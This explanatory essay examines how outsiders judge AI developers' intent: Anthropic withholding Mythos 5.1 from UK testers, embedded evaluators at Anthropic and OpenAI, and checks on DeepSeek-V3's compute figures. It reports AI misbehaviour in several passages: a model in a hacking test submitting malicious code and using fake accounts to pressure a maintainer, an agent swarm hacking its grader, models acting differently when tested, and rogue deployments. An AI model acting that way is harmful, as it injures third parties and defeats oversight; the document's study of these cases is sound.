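Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute to test. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The two shared one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had in June. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

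AISI had previously tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had also given government researchers non-public versions of its systems and internal security information. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defenses, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). British testers could presumably still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but they had missed the period when Anthropic could most easily fix weaknesses, and they didn't have the version that does the work Fable blocks.

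### A refusal without an explanation

By September 9 the Financial Times had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing the most advanced models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Both articles treated the refusal as Anthropic's own choice.

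Neither Anthropic nor the Cabinet Office explained why Mythos 5.1 was withheld from AISI or disclosed whether AISI would get it later. Anthropic's launch announcement said that the model was available only to some US organizations, and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners, some of them abroad, "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

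On the facts then public, Anthropic looked worse for withholding a powerful model from AISI because OpenAI, its main competitor, had shared one. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model in the week of its release, the same week Mythos 5.1 came out. OpenAI itself rated Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical", so Astra was hardly safer to share.

### The White House request

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, collected the responses:

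- A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".
- A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.
- AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.
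- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

In June the same office and the White House science office had already asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

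Some coverage continued to blame the developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the White House request in full, but its subheadline still called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble at home. It credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan said on October 12 that AISI would keep its early access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic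 models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was more careful about how long this would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or non-public versions of Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. It did receive a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release, and on December 2 it published findings from its pre-deployment testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

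### Did the request explain Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute at the White House's request, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed it. Politico, citing Mythos 5.1 as evidence, reported only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far". *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) went further, stating that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Establishing that would require knowing when the request reached Anthropic, since the public learned of it more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out.

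Two points support the connection. If the official was right that US review came first for every new frontier model, the policy covered Mythos 5.1 too. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it was arranging wider access with the US government, which suggests it could not lift the restriction on its own.

AISI's tests of two other models complicate this theory. AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected US organizations after a government review, and it tested Astra in September. Perhaps US officials had finished reviewing both models before AISI received them, so the policy was the same and only the timing differed. Or the administration may have tightened its policy in early September, or applied it more strictly to Anthropic.

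Another possible explanation has nothing to do with the White House. In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some of its external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. It might have withheld Mythos 5.1 because it did not yet trust AISI's test environment, or because it was annoyed that AISI had published an embarrassing report in August.

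Annoyance fits poorly with the events of October 23, when Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the incident and AISI described extensive work to improve the security of its tests. Worries about containment are harder to dismiss. They could have added to the effect of the White House request, since a company with its own reasons to delay would have found the request easy to accept.

### The arithmetic of a forced refusal

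In the earlier invented example, 90% of benign developers and 60% of those with hidden aims accept scrutiny, so a voluntary refusal lowers the probability of benign intent from 0.6 to 0.27. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a government has forbidden access, whatever the developer's intent.

Take 500 developers, of which 300 are benign and 200 have hidden aims. The government forbids access for 400 of them, 240 benign and 160 with hidden aims, and all 400 withhold their models. The other 100 can choose. Of the 60 benign ones, 6 refuse. Of the 40 with hidden aims, 16 refuse. Outsiders therefore see 246 benign developers and 176 with hidden aims withholding their models, and the probability that any one of them is benign is

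246 / (246 + 176) ≈ 0.58.

So a refusal that would have cut the observer's estimate by more than half now barely changes it. Even a small chance of a government ban makes a large difference:

| Chance that a government has forbidden access | Benign developers that withhold | Developers with hidden aims that withhold | Probability of benign intent after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 0.27 |
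| 20% | 28% | 52% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 55% | 70% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 82% | 88% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |

The percentages in the first column are estimates made before anyone sees whether the developer withholds its model. Withholding is evidence of a ban. In the 80% case, 400 of the 422 developers that withhold, or 95%, are under one. If someone has already seen the refusal, weighed the evidence and put the chance that the government caused it at 80%, the right calculation is an average of 0.6, the probability if there was a ban, and 0.27, the probability if there wasn't, with four times as much weight on the first. That gives about 0.53, which replaces the figure in the 80% row. This calculation suits Mythos 5.1 better, because people estimated the White House's role only after they knew that AISI had gone without the model.

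The arithmetic also assumes that bans fall equally on both types. If a government mostly restricted developers it had good reason to distrust, or if developers with hidden aims quietly asked for restrictions, then being under a ban would itself be evidence against a developer. In September the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to wait, and the official's stated reason was that they were American. Neither fact suggests that the White House singled out a developer because of its intentions.

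### What to check before reading a refusal

An observer first needs to know whether the developer was free to accept external testing. Anthropic could in principle have ignored the White House's request, which was weaker than a ban, but the same administration had forced two of the company's models off the market in June. After that, a benign developer and one with hidden aims would probably both have complied. The one with hidden aims might have been relieved to have an excuse, but outsiders couldn't have observed that.

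A benign developer under a government hold has some reason to say so, because the explanation would clear its name. Anthropic only hinted at such a hold. Under the unraveling argument, observers should assume the worst about that silence too, but the argument works only when a developer can speak without much harm to itself. Publicly blaming the White House for a breach with Britain could easily have hurt Anthropic more than a few weeks of British suspicion did, so its failure to explain itself is weak evidence about its intent.

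The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let American organizations similar to AISI use Mythos 5.1. If those testers were as skilled as AISI's and saw the same version, withholding it from AISI would not have hidden a dangerous capability from experts, but it could still have hidden one from the public. AISI had published an unflattering account of Mythos 5 in August, whereas CAISI, its American counterpart, was reportedly under orders not to publish its findings. A developer that worried more about bad publicity than about experts finding a dangerous capability would therefore have preferred the American testers, so a refusal can look suspicious even when equally competent testers have examined the model.

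Comparing developers helps only if they faced the same restrictions. OpenAI's decision to let AISI test Astra would count against Anthropic if both companies had been equally free to share their models that week. If the White House had already cleared Astra but not Mythos 5.1, the comparison shows only that Astra was further along in the American review.

Anthropic's history with AISI narrows the possible reasons for withholding the models. A company that has never allowed outside testing may simply have a strict secrecy policy. But Anthropic had repeatedly given AISI unreleased models, so a general fear of leaks can't explain why it stopped in September. Something must have changed, which could have been the model, the company's plans, its trust in AISI or its government's demands. Its trust in AISI and its government's demands demonstrably did change that summer, so there is much less need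 to suppose that Anthropic had discovered something it wanted to hide. An observer who knew only about the earlier cooperation might well have suspected the model or the plans.

Developers had a freer choice again once the hold ended, so their behavior after October 11 is more informative than anything they did in September. Using the invented percentages, an observer who had allowed for a possible ban and reached an estimate of 0.58 would raise it to 0.68 after seeing the developer accept testing freely. For an observer who had taken the September refusal at face value, the same acceptance would raise the estimate only from 0.27 to 0.36. AISI's early access to Mythos 5.2 is evidence of this kind, though an observer who misread the September refusal would need several more such tests to return to their original estimate.

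## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic promised to let outsiders examine the company itself as well as its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The essay proposes three steps. The first is for every leading developer to take in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with lasting access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step whether or not anyone else followed. The other two steps depend on agreement among companies and among governments.

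Amodei gave these evaluators the job of verifying that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and of reporting incidents. They also help assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, both in finished models and in the training that produces them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks.

Government testers who receive a model learn about that model, but an evaluator working inside the company can also find out whether staff ran the test it advertised. That is directly relevant to whether the company intends to keep its precautions. It is harder for the evaluator to establish whether the company plans to harm others. The assignments made public so far cover models, training and monitoring, but not what executives intend to do with the technology.

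### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got access to a model shortly before its release, after training had ended. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons.

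1. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. The model might start running without permission on the company's own computers, or tamper with its successor.
2. Risk depends on the procedures around a model as well as on the model. Testers who have only the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, or what staff do when the monitoring turns up something alarming.
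3. Models can often tell when someone is testing them. As Apollo Research (2026) explained in May, a model that is capable of deception and recognizes a test could appear harmless and then behave differently in real use.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic harm. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August.

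According to Apollo, tests of the final model could not have caught this behavior, which arose much earlier in development. That is hard to dispute, but an embedded evaluator might have missed it too. Apollo was also preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from its conclusion.

Better evidence comes from two exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. In both exercises, according to METR, the outsiders found new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found by testing a finished model.

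METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it very hard to stop. To judge the opportunity, METR had to know what safeguards the companies had in place, which it could not have learned by questioning the models.

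Lasting access also gives evaluators more chances to notice things. Suppose each month inside a company gives them a 10% chance of discovering something it is hiding, independently of the other months. After *n* months the detection probability is

*p* = 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>,

which comes to 0.27 after three months, 0.34 after four and 0.72 after a year. In the worked example, an actor with hidden aims accepted inspection only when *p* was below 0.3, so it would accept a three-month visit and refuse a four-month one. Real months are not independent, however. If the evidence is in records outside the evaluators' scope, they can spend a year in the building and *p* will still be zero.

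### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and describes early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

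METR had been working at Anthropic since before the essay. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. When Amodei made his public commitment, Anthropic already had a month's experience of what METR might look at, so the promise was less risky than it would have been for a company that had never had outside evaluators.

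METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, which matters for the honesty of the public statement. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

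Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered either point. Still, both corrections were fairly mild. Anthropic's wording was defensible, and Amodei had himself named the acceleration as his first concern in September, so METR was not exposing something the company badly wanted to hide. The episode shows that evaluators with access can notice when a public statement is more optimistic than the private evidence, and can publish their disagreement. Nobody yet knows how well they would do if a company also left a damaging fact out of the private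 version.

An earlier review had more effect. METR initially judged that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then wrote an updated review that accounted for expected changes to the report, and published both versions in May (METR, 2026). A company that only wanted a reputation for being reviewed would have had little reason to let METR publish the first version.

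### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI in response to Amodei's pledge. On November 16 the company announced a first phase with four organizations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
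- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample versions of the model saved along the way.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behavior like deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
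- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is more than any law required, and the questions are good ones, but it isn't the access an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He observed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and instead presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, under which several companies had promised to work with outside evaluators. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

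The terms cover "selected" models and records, and an assessment of one training run within "agreed access". A company that selects the material has some control over *p*. OpenAI may have set these limits to protect valuable secrets or to start with a manageable scope, and a benign developer could do either. So the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did is only weak evidence about its intent. But letting evaluators in on these terms is weaker evidence of benign intent than keeping the original promise would have been. If the scope grows after the pilot, that will be stronger evidence of benign intent than the pledge was.

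### How much assurance an audit gives

"Embedded" evaluators work inside a company, but the term doesn't indicate how much they can establish. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and many co-authors tried to set a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so testing a public model or reviewing publicly available documents doesn't count as an audit.

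The paper sets out four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much auditors must trust the company. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second covers the whole company and requires more non-public evidence and less trust in the company's statements. The third and fourth move toward continuous verification, and the fourth requires evidence that would hold up even if the company were actively trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

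An actor with hidden aims is by definition trying to deceive, so only the fourth level would settle the question of intent, and nobody can yet provide it. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to the second level. METR compared private figures with public claims but had no independent way to confirm that the private figures were complete.

### Keeping secrets on both sides

Evaluators inside a company learn things that its competitors would pay for, which makes them targets for criminals. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to paid AI services in March and had tried and failed in May to reach internal data through an entry point left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached anything sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. As one precaution, METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer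 to the models by codename.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them, and the score then means very little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation of proprietary AI can't work well unless both parties' secrets are protected, which they call *mutual privacy*. CAISI's project with OpenMined is an attempt to provide part of this protection.

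Embedding evaluators in a company protects the company's confidential information better than the evaluators'. Sensitive material can stay on the premises, which lowers the cost of testing for honest and deceptive companies alike. But evaluators who use the company's equipment may reveal what they are searching for. An honest company would gain little from knowing this, whereas one with hidden aims would learn when the evaluators were getting close. Keeping the evaluators' queries private would therefore improve the tests and make a company's acceptance of them more informative about its intent.

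### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet it is paying Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

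METR accepts no payment for its assessments. According to METR, it relies on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one developer.

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman isn't reassured when evaluators are funded by donations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about evaluators of BP and Shell that had developed this way. METR tests for a conflict of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about it would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman doubts that the arrangement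 as a whole passes this test.

Outside evaluators can have close ties to AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the organization received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and removes staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer.

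Publishing these figures lets readers discount Transluce's findings, but readers can't tell from the figures how much to discount them. An Anthropic employee who gives money to an evaluator may be hoping for a soft verdict, or may be frightened of AI and hoping for a harsh one. The criticism is most damaging when the public has only one evaluator's word to rely on. Several evaluators with different sources of money would make a soft verdict easier to spot. Anthropic and OpenAI have each engaged more than one evaluator, though each company chose its own.

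### Who can end the access

The critic SE Gyges goes further than Bak-Coleman. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Money can fix the staffing. The third point has no full reply as long as the arrangement is voluntary, and how much it matters depends on whether outsiders would notice the evaluators leaving. In METR's exercise with four companies, any of them could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose an actor with hidden aims can always see discovery coming and leave in time. In the worked example, it nets 6 if the evaluators find nothing, and loses only the 4 it has already spent if it has to leave. Its expected gain is

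6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*,

so it accepts whenever *p* is below 0.6. Without the exit, the threshold was 0.3. The right to slip away makes inspection safe for many actors that would otherwise have refused it.

Now suppose that everyone sees the actor leave, and it loses another 10 because people trust it less. Leaving is then as bad as being caught, and the threshold falls back to 0.3. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly named their evaluators, which makes it much harder for either company to end the access unnoticed. The companies could still narrow the access, and outsiders would probably find out only if the evaluators were free to tell them.

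### Evaluators who get too close

Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is only partly encouraging. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong with its oversight. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks they watched and hesitated to speak up. Embedded evaluators at AI companies lack the legal powers and government salaries that those supervisors had.

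Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has also acknowledged the effect on its work. In the four-company exercise, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it chose which redactions to fight partly based on its need for good relations with the companies.

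That need limits the benefit of long stays. If evaluators have a 0.72 chance of noticing a hidden practice in a year but would report only 40% of what they notice, the effective detection probability is 0.29, which is no longer enough to deter the actor in the example. Rotating staff would help, but it would remove people who have learned where to look.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, favors a different remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that scientists elsewhere can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. She also doubts that companies currently make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Apollo Research has instead seen an advantage in having an evaluator review sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which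 protects secrets. That works if the public already trusts the evaluator. Since the evaluators' independence is in dispute, Cotra has the stronger argument, at least until some evaluators have built up a record.

### Whether bad news gets out

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they had freely shared their highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

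METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research has similar rights at OpenAI, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

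These rights restore some of the pressure to disclose that unraveling creates. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic know what sort of thing is missing and who removed it. If the report had been edited silently, they wouldn't know that anything was missing. They still can't assume the worst, because a benign company with valuable secrets would make many of the same cuts. But METR has read the removed material and can object if the redactions make its conclusions misleading.

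Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that the team had skipped a safety test, Apollo would need one of these forms of confirmation before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company advance notice of the kind of discovery that embedded access is supposed to make possible.

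### Incidents and subpoenas

Developers might also fear that regulators will use what they disclose. A Federal Trade Commission investigation that began in summer 2026 is a possible test of whether that fear is justified. CBS News reported in October that the commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

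Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that summer that their AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers, and the commission was asking about incidents. The public record doesn't establish that these disclosures led to the subpoenas. The two companies are also among the most prominent in AI, the commission's request covered privacy as well as incidents, and the victims of a break-in might have reported it anyway. Showing that disclosure was the cause would require a comparable company that kept a similar incident quiet and received no subpoena, and such a company would be hard to find because the incident would still be secret.

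Even the suspicion could make other developers more guarded, since an investigation is expensive whatever it finds. But the commission is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so an embedded evaluator's report could help a company that keeps its promises defend itself against a charge of deception. If the company has been quietly breaking them, the evaluator could provide evidence against it.

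## Publishing the computing power used: DeepSeek-V3 and later disclosures

A developer gives up much less by publishing how much computing power went into a model than by giving outside evaluators access, because it admits nobody and chooses what the figure covers. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published such a figure for its model V3, with enough detail for outsiders to test it with simple arithmetic.

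*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens it learned from (words or pieces of words), and then by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Outsiders can also multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how many operations each performed per second. If a developer publishes enough information for both methods, the two estimates should agree.

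A rival can use these figures to work out how much the developer spent and how efficiently. It can also guess at the model's capability, because more training compute generally produces a better model when the methods are similar. People worried about AI mostly want to know how big the project is, but the developer can't publish the figures for them without also informing rivals.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

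The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures computing power in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for China to comply with US export rules.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
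| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total isn't a record of what DeepSeek paid. Directly below its cost calculation, DeepSeek warned that the total left out earlier research and experiments. The company used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which processed each trillion tokens in 3.7 days and finished pre-training in under two months.

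### The check an outsider can do

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so 37 billion is the right number for the calculation:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training equal about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. An H800 peaks at roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on the less precise 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the heavy arithmetic. The chips therefore ran at about 17% of the 8-bit peak, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. That is plausible, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

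If the implied speed had been 3,000 trillion operations per second per GPU, the published figures could not all have been true. Even at full 8-bit speed, the training would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours, so the check rules out any claim below that. It is much weaker against other misstatements. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many GPU-hours as it reported, the chips would have run half as fast, as they might for a less skilled team. If it had trained on twice as many tokens for twice as long and then halved both numbers in its report, the implied speed would be the same.

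DeepSeek would still risk being caught if it lied about efficiency by a large margin. It released the model, so anyone can confirm V3's parameter count and test how good it is. It also described its engineering at length, so competitors with their own H800s could try to match the speed.

### What the arithmetic can't reach

The biggest gap in DeepSeek's table, which the company acknowledged, is that it leaves out earlier experiments. For example, its engineers tested 8-bit arithmetic on models of two smaller sizes, training for about a trillion tokens, before using it for V3. Few developers publish enough to show how much such experiments add. IBM and the software company Writer do, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM put the cost of one small model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run accounted for $2 million.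 Writer spent $7 to $8 million, about four-fifths of it on computing and the rest on research and development. If pre-training was a fifth of DeepSeek's total, V3 cost about $27 million, and if it was four-fifths, about $7 million. Two companies are too few for a firm estimate, but the range shows how much the total depends on which work is counted.

The post-training figure is suspiciously small for a related reason. The table omits the cost of a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, whose output DeepSeek used to help teach V3 to reason.

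Observers also can't learn much from the published run about what else the company was doing. The one cluster that DeepSeek named could deliver 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year, and the V3 run used less than 16% of that. Any other clusters would add to the computing power left unexplained. Brundage regards this as a general problem for large organizations. Unless someone can rule out big secret computing projects, such as a data center built from black-market chips, observers will keep suspecting a government or military even after it has shown that particular projects are benign.

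A count of tokens or GPU-hours also doesn't show where the data and the chips came from. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek has faced several investigations into whether it obtained restricted Nvidia hardware through intermediaries in Singapore.

### How people took the figure

The number became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many of its chips. Fortune (2026) credited V3 and R1 with showing that a model trained on a "relatively tiny budget" could perform at the frontier.

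Later accounts often omitted DeepSeek's caveat that its figure excluded research. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient. It also attributes the figure to a version of V3 from March 2025, three months after DeepSeek published its table. OpenAI has not published a comparable table for GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two figures cover the same costs.

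Dario Amodei made the best-known objection in an essay on export controls that January. He argued that it was wrong to compare the price of one training run with the billions that American companies spend in total, though he didn't accuse DeepSeek of inventing the number. He also cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and declined to be more exact. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chips, but he was right about the comparison, and DeepSeek's own caveat supports him.

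### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

In September 2025 DeepSeek put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. It disclosed less about the hardware for its next big model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two versions. From these figures an outsider can calculate that training took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times as many as for V3 and just under the 10<sup>25</sup> at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But neither the introduction, where the V3 paper had its cost table, nor the account of pre-training gives GPU-hours, cost or cluster size. Without those figures, nobody can repeat for V4 the check that was possible for V3.

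The estimate for V4 is also rougher. DeepSeek's engineers encountered spikes in the model's error rate and sometimes had to retrain from an earlier saved state. The token count presumably leaves out the discarded training. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a fairly serious training failure occurred in mid-2025, when the company was adapting to different chips. A failed run can use as much computing power as a successful one, but it produces no model from which outsiders could estimate the amount.

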